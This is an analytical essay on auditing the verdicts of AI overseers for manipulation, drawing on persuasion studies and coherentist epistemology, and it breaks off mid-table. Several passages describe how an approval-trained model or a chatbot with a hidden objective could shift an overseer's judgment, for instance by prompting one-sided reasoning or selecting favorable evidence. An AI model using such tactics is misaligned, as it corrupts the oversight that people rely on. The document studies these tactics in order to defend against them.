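# Does a broad change in an overseer's verdicts show genuine learning? Counterexamples and the evidence that remains

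## What is compared when an overseer's judgment is audited for manipulation?

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or an AI model whose judgments developers use to grade, approve or correct an AI system's output. Developers need overseers because no formula can check for much of what they want from a system, such as sound medical advice or an honest summary of a long report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Other overseers work on finished systems, approving an agent's actions or reading samples of its output for mistakes. AI models also do much of this work, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of model overseers, describes the practice as standard.

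All of this depends on the overseer's judgment holding up while she works, and there is reason to doubt that it does, because the material she judges also affects her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An audit for manipulation compares an overseer's judgments before and after she sees the system's output, to find out whether the system has corrupted her judgment or taught her something.

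### How a persuasive system can change its overseer

The AI safety writer Wei Dai separates two problems. One is that well-meaning AI may corrupt human values by accident. People's values make sense in the situations they know, and an AI that gives them new powers or temptations may move them into unfamiliar situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt. While trying to help, it may also produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. The other problem is deliberate manipulation, where someone uses an AI to push other people's values in a direction that benefits the AI's owner. Dai thinks manipulating people is easier than protecting them, because it is simple to measure whether a target has been persuaded, so an AI can learn to persuade. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear way to do that.

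Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained to win human approval probably has an incentive to get it by any available means, whatever its designers intended. For example, a language model's authoritative tone may lead raters to approve wrong answers. Keeping the overseer away from persuasive material also has a drawback. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, an essay on teaching AI systems to be helpful and leave the user in control, Dai argues that an AI that learns from a person in large chunks risks corrupting that person, while one that learns in small chunks misses knowledge people can apply only to a whole task.

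The effect is large enough to measure in a single conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful objective. People who received no warnings moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those who saw live warnings about its tactics moved 3.3. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has been manipulated.

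Manipulation can be hard to identify from a transcript. In a study by Smith and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labeled the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 of the chatbot's replies. They agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). This is a good reason to examine the overseer's verdicts as well as what the system told her.

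### The audit, step by step

A verdict is an overseer's recorded judgment on one test item. The exposure is whatever arguments, evidence or outputs she encounters between two tests.

1. The auditor chooses a fixed set of items, each a question together with an AI system's answer, and records the overseer's verdict on every one. This record is the snapshot. With a model overseer, a saved copy of the model can serve as the snapshot, which lets the auditor put new items to the old version later.
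2. The exposure happens, either in the ordinary course of grading or in a staged conversation.
3. The overseer judges the same items again, in a new order and preferably without knowing which ones are repeats.
4. The auditor subtracts the earlier verdict from the later one, item by item.

The subtraction shows the size of a change but not its cause. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating every departure from a person's starting point as harm. People change without being manipulated, and many changes are improvements, as when a news service updates somebody's beliefs. They discuss attempts to estimate "natural shifts" instead, the changes a person would have gone through without the system. In an audit, a second overseer who takes both tests but skips the exposure can provide a rough estimate.

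*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison in nine studies with 10,101 participants. People rated a belief or preference, then either talked with a Google model that had been given a side to argue or turned over cards with one-sided information, and then rated it again. In a task about choosing a nutritional supplement, the cards strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the model did when its instructions contained a goal but no manipulative tactics. Without the card group, an auditor might have credited the model with changes that reading any one-sided information would produce. Even with the card group, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because honest and manipulative influence can both change a rating.

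The auditor can also check which of the overseer's verdicts changed. Neither of these experiments measured that. Smith and colleagues collected ratings of eight statements before the conversation, but afterwards participants re-rated only the one they had discussed, so nobody knows whether their ratings of the other seven changed.

### Four classes of item

Take an overseer who grades a medical-advice model's answers from 0 to 10, and imagine two different things happening to her between tests.

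In the trial case, she learns that researchers fabricated one drug trial. That trial was the only support for prescribing a new migraine drug, and no other answer in the test set relies on it.

In the wish case, the model persuades her that a patient's stated wish always outranks a doctor's caution, using only stories of patients who want to leave hospital early. The principle is too broad because "always" includes patients who are delirious or have misunderstood the risk. It still has some appeal, since doctors owe great respect to the wishes of patients who can decide for themselves.

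To see how far either change reaches, the auditor sorts the test items into four classes.

| Class of item | Trial case | Wish case |
|---|---|---|
| Items the exposure was about | Answers recommending the migraine drug. Grades fall. | Answers to patients who want to leave hospital early. Grades rise where the answer agrees and fall where it urges them to stay. |
| Items under the same principle | Answers recommending other drugs, each on the strength of one trial. No change. | Answers to patients who want antibiotics for a cold, or want to stop taking insulin. Grades move in the same way. |
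| Items that share a fact with the exposure | Answers about mixing the migraine drug with alcohol, which rest on separate laboratory work. No change. | Answers about the risk of blood clots after surgery, where no patient has expressed a wish. No change. |
| Negative controls | A correct but clumsy explanation of how to read a thermometer. No change. | The same explanation. No change. |

A negative control is an item whose score neither learning nor the suspected manipulation should change. The explanation in the table is deliberately clumsy because a perfect one would already score 10, so its score could not rise if the overseer had grown more generous.

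Which of the other three classes an item belongs to depends on the exposure. An answer about insulin falls under the relevant principle in the wish case but is unrelated to the trial case. This makes the audit hard to plan, because the auditor has to collect verdicts before anyone knows what the system will argue. A wide test set helps, and if the overseer is a model, saving a copy of it removes the difficulty. In either case, the auditor should sort the items before looking at the second round of verdicts. Otherwise it is too easy to find a principle afterwards that happens to cover whichever verdicts changed.

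### Localized, broad, coherent and uniform change

A localized change affects only the items the exposure was directly about. A broad change also affects items the exposure never mentioned. A change is coherent if its parts fit together, as if they followed from one principle or belief. A change can be broad without being coherent. For example, an overseer who has started grading carelessly may show changes throughout the test set that reflect no common principle or belief.

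Before applying any of these labels the auditor has to remove a fourth pattern, the uniform shift. An overseer who grows lenient over the months, or tired over an afternoon, may move every grade by about the same amount. That is certainly broad, and it even looks orderly, but it has no content. The negative controls expose it, because they move along with everything else. The correction is one more subtraction:

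adjusted change = (later grade − earlier grade) − (average change on the negative controls)

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, with a median gap of 23 days. Each researcher rated one human-written idea in both rounds, without being told beforehand that anything would repeat. Ratings of this idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, though the rise could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The second round also included new AI-written ideas, picked by a system tuned to the first-round ratings, and these scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier batch. After subtracting each researcher's drift on the repeated idea, Zhang and colleagues found no improvement left. They also found no significant change in how the researchers weighed originality, clarity and six other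 criteria, so any drift was in how leniently they scored.

A version of this problem also affects AI overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that showing an AI judge a record of the steps another model took shifts the threshold the judge applies. That shift can change verdicts on many unrelated items at once without the judge forming a new belief about any of them.

In the same experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one person's rating of one idea had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise, so a single changed grade is weak evidence. With twenty items in each class and independent errors, the equivalent threshold for a difference between two class averages would be about 1.4 points. This is only a rough guide, because medical answers may well be easier to grade consistently than research ideas.

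Plain averages can also hide a coherent change completely. Suppose in the wish case the answers that go along with the patient gain four points and the cautious answers lose four. The average change is zero, though her grading has reversed. The auditor therefore needs to record which way the suspected principle would push each item's grade, and count a change in that direction as positive.

### Where learning ends and manipulation begins

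Genuine learning is a change in judgment caused by evidence or reasons, in proportion to what they support. Manipulation is influence that would change the verdict whether or not the evidence supported the change. Both definitions depend on the cause of a change rather than its pattern. Applying them requires knowing what the overseer would have concluded had the evidence been different, which no auditor observes directly.

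Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, although most people would call them manipulative. In a standard disputed case from medicine, a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation mentions its 90% survival rate but not its 10% death rate. The number is accurate, but philosophers disagree about whether choosing it for its effect is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues count some true statements as manipulative, such as telling a person about recent plane crashes to keep them off a flight.

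Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that the target can scrutinize, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer, and defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal by means that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons. He holds that a politician who gives voters good arguments only because they happen to win votes is still being manipulative.

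The politician's voters may still have learned something, if they followed the arguments and would have rejected bad ones. A model whose training rewards approval closely resembles that politician, and on Klenk's view much of what it tells an overseer might count as manipulation (though Klenk concedes the danger of applying the term too broadly to generative AI). But an auditor deciding whether to keep an overseer's new verdicts needs to know whether her judgment still follows the evidence, and the definitions above use that test to decide what counts as manipulation.

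### The coherence heuristic

Since the auditor cannot observe the cause, it is tempting to infer it from the pattern. The coherence heuristic is a proposed test that does this. Once the auditor has subtracted any uniform shift, the rule is:

- if the remaining change is broad and coherent, treat it as genuine learning;
- if the remaining change is localized, treat it as manipulation.

The inference from broad change to learning rests on the idea that understanding carries over to new cases, while a trick works only on the material it was made for. How much a pattern should change the auditor's mind depends on how many times more often learning produces it than manipulation does, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

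The rule can give the wrong answer in both of the medical overseer's cases. In the trial case, her grades fall for the migraine drug and nowhere else, so the auditor concludes that somebody manipulated her. If the trial was in fact fabricated, the auditor is wrong, and restoring the snapshot brings back her approval of a drug with no evidence behind it. In the wish case, her grades on hospital discharge, antibiotics and insulin all move in the direction of one principle, so the auditor concludes that she has learned something. If the model planted the principle and would have persuaded her of it however weak the reasons were, the auditor is wrong again. Her new grades then go into training, and the model learns to agree with a patient who wants to stop taking insulin.

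## Why would broad, coherent change look like learning?

The coherence heuristic gives the wrong answer in both of the medical overseer's cases, but it could still be right most of the time. Four arguments suggest that it is. Two are reasons to think that learning spreads, and two are reasons to think that manipulation stays local.

### A general belief has many consequences

Anyone who believes a general claim has reason to accept what follows from it. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, give the example that believing it is sunny out implies believing it is daytime. They treat agreement with a statement as only one sign of believing it. A belief should also affect what a person infers and how she acts, and because beliefs are part of larger mental models of how the world works, a real change in one should have wide and coherent effects. Researchers who study language models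 also treat generality as one criterion of belief.

Suppose the medical overseer learns that a treatment can halve a risk and still help almost nobody, since halving a risk of 2 in 10,000 spares one patient in 10,000. Until now she has given high grades to answers that cite a "50% reduction" without the starting risk. If she has understood the point, she should grade those answers lower, whether they are about cholesterol pills, cancer screening or vitamin supplements. Her grades for answers that give both numbers should not change. An auditor who knows what she read can write these predictions down before the second test. If a dozen of them come true, a trick that worked on one answer about cholesterol pills is a poor explanation of the change.

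A false general belief has just as many consequences, though. Someone who comes to believe, wrongly, that natural remedies are always safer than synthetic ones will also change many verdicts, and the new verdicts will be consistent with each other. So this argument helps an auditor distinguish a real belief from a memorized response, but it doesn't help them judge whether the belief is true.

### Transfer as a test of understanding

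Teachers have a similar problem, because a student who has memorized the answers can get the same mark as one who understands them. They solve it by setting new questions. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to others, and notes that two kinds of teaching that look equally good on a test of memory can look very different on a test of transfer.

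In an early twentieth-century experiment, two groups of children threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group heard an explanation of this and the other only practiced. With the target 12 inches down, both groups did equally well. When the experimenters moved it to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better, because they could work out how to adjust their aim.

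The same thing happens in geometry. Some students learned to find the area of a parallelogram by seeing that a triangle cut from one end fits onto the other to make a rectangle. Others memorized a procedure and a formula. Both groups could solve ordinary parallelogram problems, but only the first could handle unfamiliar shapes, to which the others responded, "We haven't had that yet."

In an audit, the items the exposure was about correspond to the target at 12 inches, and other items under the same principle correspond to the target at 4 inches. But the experimenters could see whether a dart hit the target, while auditors often have no answer key. Children who had learned a wrong rule about how light bends would also have adjusted their aim at the new depth, and they would have missed. An auditor who records only that verdicts changed on new items is like someone who can see the children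 adjust their aim but not where the darts land.

Failure to transfer is also weaker evidence than success. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, distinguish near transfer, such as driving a truck after learning to drive a car, from far transfer between distant subjects. They say that few programs produce far transfer, and suspect that some reported successes are false positives. Their own data come from an exception, a trial in thirty schools in which a three-year reading program also raised math scores a year after it ended. Better reading explained about half of that gain.

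Even impressive learning can be narrow. The National Research Council describes a college student who practiced for more than a year until he could repeat 70 or more digits, up from about seven. He treated groups of digits as running times, which he knew well, and when the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about seven. An auditor should therefore check whether a change spreads to items that share a principle with the exposure, but should not expect it to spread much further.

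### Keeping many verdicts consistent takes work

A manipulator needs one convincing story to change one verdict, but changing twenty consistently requires avoiding conflicts among 190 pairs of verdicts (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and making each new verdict fit what the overseer already knows. Consistency is easier for someone teaching the overseer the truth, because true claims cannot contradict each other.

Each extra verdict also gives her another opportunity to notice that something is wrong. Suppose she has an independent 5% chance of noticing each time. A manipulator would then get a single false verdict past her 95% of the time, but all twenty only 36% of the time.

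Direct evidence for this argument is thin, and the closest parallel comes from school exams. When officials judge schools by their test scores, teachers have an incentive to coach students on the kinds of question that usually appear, and scores can rise more than knowledge does. Researchers call this score inflation, and most have looked for it by comparing results with those from a lower-stakes test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of a different method, which places audit items inside the main test. The trials used math tests in three grades where earlier work had already documented inflation, and the audit items often performed as expected, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect. The method follows the same reasoning as the coherence heuristic. Coaching for predictable questions takes less effort than teaching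 the whole subject, so a gain that appears only on those questions is suspicious.

The argument that a broad change takes more work to manipulate assumes that the manipulator has to change each verdict separately. In the wish case, the model told stories only about patients who wanted to leave hospital, and the overseer applied the principle to antibiotics and insulin herself. Her own reasoning kept her verdicts consistent, with no extra work by the model.

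### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Some influences hardly engage a person's reasoning. In the illusory truth effect, for example, people judge a statement to be truer because they have encountered it before, even somewhere that gave them no reason to believe it, such as a true-or-false quiz. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

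If repetition only makes a statement familiar, its influence should be limited to that statement. An overseer who has read that a drug is "well tolerated" in thirty answers may grade the thirty-first answer containing the phrase more generously, but she has no new reason to change her other grades.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied people whose work resembles an overseer's. The participants were 199 employees of a content moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, the original 16 and 32 new ones. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines to be true and 48.5% of the repeated ones. This 3.2-point difference was about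 as large for false headlines as for true ones.

In a second experiment, with 239 other moderators, Lin and colleagues had some of them rate the headlines for accuracy on first reading instead of for how interesting they were. For this group, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. An overseer who checks answers for accuracy from the start may therefore be better protected from this effect than one who grades them for tone or style.

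The experiment cannot show that the effect stays local, because every headline was about the pandemic and the new headlines were the baseline. If reading the first 16 had made all COVID-19 headlines seem truer, the baseline would have risen too, and the comparison would not have revealed the broader effect. The researchers would have needed a group that saw no headlines beforehand to detect it.

Mikell and Powell directly tested whether seeing a statement affects how people rate related statements they have not seen. They showed people a series of statements and warned them that some were true and some false. One false statement was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it was held during both world wars. Another was that no American astronaut has died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which conflicts with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia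 in 2003. Later, people rated new statements about the wartime races and about Columbia.

In all three of Mikell and Powell's experiments, people rated a statement they hadn't seen before as truer if an earlier one had implied it and less true if an earlier one had contradicted it. The lower ratings matter more, because familiarity could explain a rise but not a fall. Mikell and Powell conclude that people had partly come to believe the false statements, despite the warning, and had drawn inferences from them.

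The shifts were small, at 0.17, 0.38 and 0.14 on the scale of the statistical model. The first and third were only just distinguishable from zero, and the third was not distinguishable from zero in a secondary analysis that reduced the answers to true or false. But in the second experiment, repetition had a broadly similar effect on implied statements (0.38) and on the repeated statements themselves (0.52). So the effect of repetition can spread to implied statements, and when it does, the change is coherent.

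An audit of one person would probably miss both kinds of effect. Repetition raised the moderators' accuracy ratings by 0.10 on a six-point scale, but a difference between two classes of twenty items had to be roughly 1.4 points out of 10 for an audit to detect it. A localized change large enough for an auditor to notice probably has a cause other than familiarity.

### Does thinking make a change spread?

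The arguments about belief and transfer both suggest that a change spreads because the person has thought about it. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Extended Persuasion*. Elaboration is psychologists' term for how much a person thinks about a message, and earlier research had linked more elaboration to attitudes that last longer and guide behavior more. Bustos and colleagues reasoned that thinking also connects an attitude to others in memory, so changing one should affect those connected to it.

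In Study 1, 213 students listed either the good points or the bad points of the Mediterranean diet. The researchers measured thinking by the number of thoughts each student listed, up to seven. The students then rated the diet and, in what they believed was a separate study, rated how positive their opinion of overweight people was.

Across the whole sample, students' attitudes toward the diet and toward overweight people were almost unrelated. But among students who had listed many thoughts, those who thought less of the diet tended to think better of overweight people. The slope of this relationship was 0.26 for students one standard deviation above the average number of thoughts and −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for those one standard deviation below it.

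The interaction between thinking and attitude to the diet was small (f² = .026). It explained variation equal to 2.6% of what the model left unexplained. Counting thoughts is also an imperfect measure of thinking, because students who write more may know more about diets or care more about being consistent.

Study 2 dealt with this by controlling how much people could think. Bustos and colleagues asked 157 adults to memorize a number, three digits long for half of them and eleven for the rest. The longer number left less capacity for anything else. Everyone then read three arguments for coffee (such as that it protects against dementia) or three against it (such as that it can cause stomach ulcers), and rated coffee and chocolate. The slope between the two ratings was 0.68 with the short number and 0.33 with the long one. The interaction was again small (f² = .043), but this time the researchers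 had themselves caused the difference in thinking.

The studies connect spread with effort, but leave open whether it has anything to do with truth. Thoughtful changes seem to be better connected than thoughtless ones, which appears to support the heuristic. But Bustos and colleagues told the students in Study 1 to think on one side only, and chose the side at random. A student who lists only the faults of a healthy diet may be working hard, but she is not weighing the evidence. A model could exploit this by asking the medical overseer to write down every reason why a patient's wish should prevail, but no reasons against.

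The change also may not have spread far. In Study 1, the assigned direction of thought moved attitudes to the diet by about 1.4 points on a nine-point scale but did not reliably move attitudes to overweight people (p = .117). In Study 2, the message about coffee affected ratings of chocolate (p = .022), but there was no sign that this effect was larger for people who were free to think.

The association between the two attitudes increased with thinking, but that can happen without a change in one attitude causing a change in the other. People who like coffee may have liked chocolate all along, and those with fewer distractions may report their tastes more consistently. Bustos and colleagues measured each attitude only once, after the persuasion, so they could not compare a person's attitudes before and after. An auditor with an earlier snapshot of the overseer can compare its verdicts before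 and after the change.

### When spread favors learning

For a broad, coherent change to count as evidence of learning, it has to be more probable under learning than under manipulation:

P(broad, coherent change | learning) > P(broad, coherent change | manipulation)

The vertical bar means "given". Even if learned changes usually spread, a broad change is evidence of learning only if manipulated changes spread less often. If 80% of both learned and manipulated changes spread, the Bayes factor (the left side divided by the right) is 1, and an auditor who finds a broad change should be as suspicious as before. The rule about localized change depends on the same inequality, because if every change is either localized or broad and coherent, broad change is more probable under learning only when localized change is more probable under manipulation.

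The arguments about belief and transfer suggest that learning is likely to produce broad, coherent change, at least when the overseer has learned something general. How likely manipulation is to produce such change depends on the method. Repetition, or working on one verdict at a time, may well be unlikely to produce it, but getting the overseer to think hard about a false general principle could be as likely to produce it as learning is.

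## Does coherence show that a change of mind is sound?

If an overseer's new verdicts fit together well, does that alone give an auditor some reason to trust them? Philosophers have argued about a general version of this question since at least the 1930s, in debates over what makes a belief justified.

### The coherence theory of justification

People usually justify one belief by citing another. A student who expects to pass an exam may mention how well she has prepared, and someone can then ask how she knows that, and so on. Foundationalists end this regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about what one is seeing. Coherentists deny that support has to run in a line. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, if that system is coherent enough, and that a single belief gets its justification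 from its place in the system.

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many modern coherentists treat coherence as a sign of truth, though they do not usually think it makes a belief true. In the same way, a court trusts several doubtful witnesses more when their stories agree. The coherence heuristic relies on a similar idea.

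Coherence is hard to define. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set of claims is coherent if each one is more probable given all the others. These three claims pass this test: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day.

Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) describes a set of claims that don't fit together even though each is supported by another. In a certain town, all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties. Four claims are made about a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes parties, he is in his eighties, and he watches birds. The first two claims imply each other, as do the last two, but the first pair makes the second very unlikely. An auditor who checks only that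 every changed verdict has some support among the others could likewise accept a set of verdicts that conflict.

Later definitions measure coherence numerically, but they can give different scores to the same claims. Suppose a robbery has ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses both name Steve, and two others both say it was Steve, Martin or David. One measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is, giving each pair of witnesses the maximum score of 1. Another divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities, giving 10 to the pair who name Steve and 3.3 to the other pair, because agreement on something specific is more striking. Philosophers have not settled on either measure, so an auditor has no standard scale for judging whether a change is coherent.

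### Many incompatible systems are equally coherent

Olsson points out that a well-written novel is coherent, perhaps more so than reality. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, and it doesn't guarantee a connection to the world outside them. The alternative-systems objection adds that for any coherent system of beliefs, there are other systems that are just as coherent and contradict it. If coherence were enough for justification, people who believed any of these systems would be justified, although at most one of the systems could be entirely true.

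In the wish case, the medical overseer came to believe that a patient's stated wish always outranks a doctor's caution. Another model could persuade a colleague that a doctor's caution always outranks a patient's wish. The colleague's grades on hospital discharge, antibiotics and insulin would also change, and would fit together equally well, but they would move in the opposite direction. The coherence heuristic would classify both changes as genuine learning. At least one of these overseers is wrong, and probably both are, since neither principle allows exceptions.

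Coherentists usually respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gave it to beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference. The philosopher Paul Thagard, who bases coherence on how well claims explain one another, gives descriptions of observations some acceptability of their own. On these views, coherence strengthens beliefs that already have a connection to the world.

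In an audit, the closest equivalent would be a set of cases where the auditor knows what happened to the patient. If the overseer's grades on those cases became more accurate, and her other grades fit with them, that fit would be some evidence that her change of mind was sound. But this works better for factual beliefs than for the wish principle, because knowing what happened to a patient does not settle how much weight the patient's wishes deserved.

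Signs of incoherence are often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, even if their absence proves little. For example, an overseer who now approves of stopping insulin on request but objects to stopping blood pressure pills on request needs to explain why the two cases differ.

### A better story can be less likely to be true

In 1994, the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making beliefs more coherent can make them less likely to be true. Merricks quotes their example in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995). A detective believes that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, because Dunnit had a motive and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. Another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time, so the detective's beliefs don't fit together well. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the distant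 witness mistook for him, and adding this belief makes all her beliefs fit together.

Imagine 1,000 investigations with the same motive, witnesses and alibi. The suspect is guilty in 500 of them, and in 90 of those 500 the distant witness saw a twin. She also saw a twin in 10 of the 500 where the suspect is innocent.

- The probability that the suspect is guilty is 500/1,000, or 0.50.
- The probability that he is guilty and the witness saw a twin is 90/1,000, or 0.09.

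The larger set of beliefs is more coherent but less than a fifth as likely to be entirely true. Whenever someone adds a belief that could be false even if her other beliefs are true, the whole set becomes less likely to be true.

Merricks accepts the arithmetic but thinks Klein and Warfield should ask instead whether each belief becomes more probable. People want true beliefs, and someone who wanted only to avoid false ones could do so by believing almost nothing. Among the 100 investigations with a twin, the suspect is guilty in 90, so adding the twin raises the probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.90.

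Luc Bovens and Olsson objected in 2002 on different grounds, that Klein and Warfield's comparison leaves out the detective's evidence for the twin. Suppose she found a birth record that is 100 times as likely to turn up if there is a twin as if there isn't. The 900 investigations without a twin then count for only 9, and the probability that Dunnit is guilty and has a twin becomes 90/(90 + 10 + 9), or 0.83. The larger set is now more probable than the smaller one was before she found the record.

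Merricks's question is more useful for an audit, because the overseer's grades go into training one at a time and most of them can be right even if one is wrong. But in the example, it was the birth record that raised the story's probability from 0.09 to 0.83. If the detective had thought of the twin only because it made the story work, the story would have been just as coherent, but its probability would have stayed at 0.09.

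### Agreement counts only between independent sources

Lewis explained that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the best explanation is usually that the story is true, because each liar could have told any of a huge number of other stories. He also saw that this reasoning fails if the witnesses worked together. If it didn't, unreliable reporters could make their story more likely to be true just by meeting beforehand to agree on it.

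Suppose a witness is four times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her report then favors the claim 4 to 1. If a second, equally reliable witness makes the same report without having heard the first, the two reports together favor the claim 16 to 1 (4 × 4). A claim that started with a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 0.5 after one report and 0.8 after both.

Now suppose the other witness only repeats what she heard. Her report would have matched the first whether or not the claim was true, so it adds no evidence. Together the two reports favor the claim only 4 to 1, and its probability stays at 0.5.

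Olsson notes that a little influence between witnesses weakens the evidence from their agreement but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each witness, reporting independently, would assert a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, but half the time the second witness copies the first. Once the first has asserted the claim, the second will assert it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Her report therefore favors the claim by 1.5 to 1, and the two reports together favor it by 6 to 1.

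Olsson proved that, under the usual definition of independence, agreement among independent witnesses cannot create credibility if each witness has none of her own. BonJour had thought it could. But if each report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, then any number of agreeing reports is also equally likely either way.

An overseer who learns from a single assistant is much like someone who hears a witness and then a second person repeating her testimony. The assistant may give the overseer two arguments that each seem to favor a conclusion 4 to 1, but if it would have produced both whatever the truth was, together they provide no more evidence than its decision to argue for that conclusion. Consulting a second copy of the same model is unlikely to help much, since it will tend to make the same mistakes.

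The overseer's own verdicts are not independent of each other either, so twenty grades that all follow from the wish principle provide no more evidence than one.

### The impossibility results and the replies to them

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherence makes truth more likely, even when the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable. Olsson published a different proof in 2005.

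Bovens and Hartmann (2006) give a numerical version in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They compare two sets of three claims, all reported by independent and equally reliable sources. Before the reports, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how the remaining probability is distributed.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
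| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports worth 10 to 1 each | 61% | 65% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports worth 2 to 1 each | 17% | 15% |

The last two rows come from a formula that divides the probability of no false claims by a weighted sum of all four possibilities:

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

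Here a₀ is the starting probability that no claim is false, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is, and so on. The weight x is 1/10 for reports worth 10 to 1 and 1/2 for reports worth 2 to 1. With good reports, two false claims are unlikely to both get through, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more common in Set A. With poor reports, pairs of false claims also matter, and these are much more common in Set B.

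Any measure that depends only on the starting probabilities must rank the sets the same way in both situations. Ranking A as more coherent conflicts with the row for good reports, and ranking B as more coherent conflicts with the row for poor reports. A tie conflicts with both rows, because the probabilities differ in each.

Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. He shows that for any measure of coherence that varies with the probability of the claim, there is some assumption about how likely the witnesses are to be reliable under which the more coherent of two cases is the less probable.

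Coherentists have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked, when some pairs may have no order. Michael Huemer questions the standard definition of independence. Olsson objects that this definition works well in many other fields, and that abandoning it may save coherentism but make it uninteresting. In *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), Poston argues that the results have limited significance for epistemology. For example, he thinks they may not apply to Thagard's kind of coherence, which depends on explanation.

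Staffan Angere's reply helps an auditor most. He tested the common measures of coherence in computer simulations and found that, with almost all of them, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, go further, arguing that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. A heuristic needs only such a tendency, so the impossibility results do not refute the use of coherence as one.

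Dependence between sources is a more serious problem for the argument from coherence. Bovens and Hartmann assume that sources are independent because sources that act in unison are no better than a single source. Even if coherent reports from independent witnesses tend to be true, this gives little support to an overseer's new beliefs when they all came from one assistant.

### A perfectly coherent update on selected evidence

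An overseer can also reason flawlessly and still be misled. Suppose the medical overseer gives a probability of 0.2 to W, the claim that patients who overrule their doctors generally do no worse. She thinks an answer that supports leaving hospital early has a 0.9 chance of being good advice if W is true and a 0.3 chance if W is false. Her overall probability that the answer is good advice is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

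The assistant shows her three follow-up reports, each of which seems to favor W by 2:1, and doesn't mention any others. She treats them as independent and doubles her odds on W for each one, which raises them from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. The chance that the answer is good advice rises to 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.3, or 0.70.

Her new beliefs are coherent, and every other verdict that depends on W changes by the right amount. But if the assistant chose the reports, she has used the wrong evidence. In that case, she has learned only that the assistant could find three favorable reports, and how strongly that supports W depends on how many it had to choose from. Suppose each report favors W two-thirds of the time if W is true and one-third of the time if W is false, and the assistant shows three favorable reports whenever it can.

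| Reports the assistant could choose from | How strongly three favorable reports support W | Probability W should have | Probability that the answer is good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
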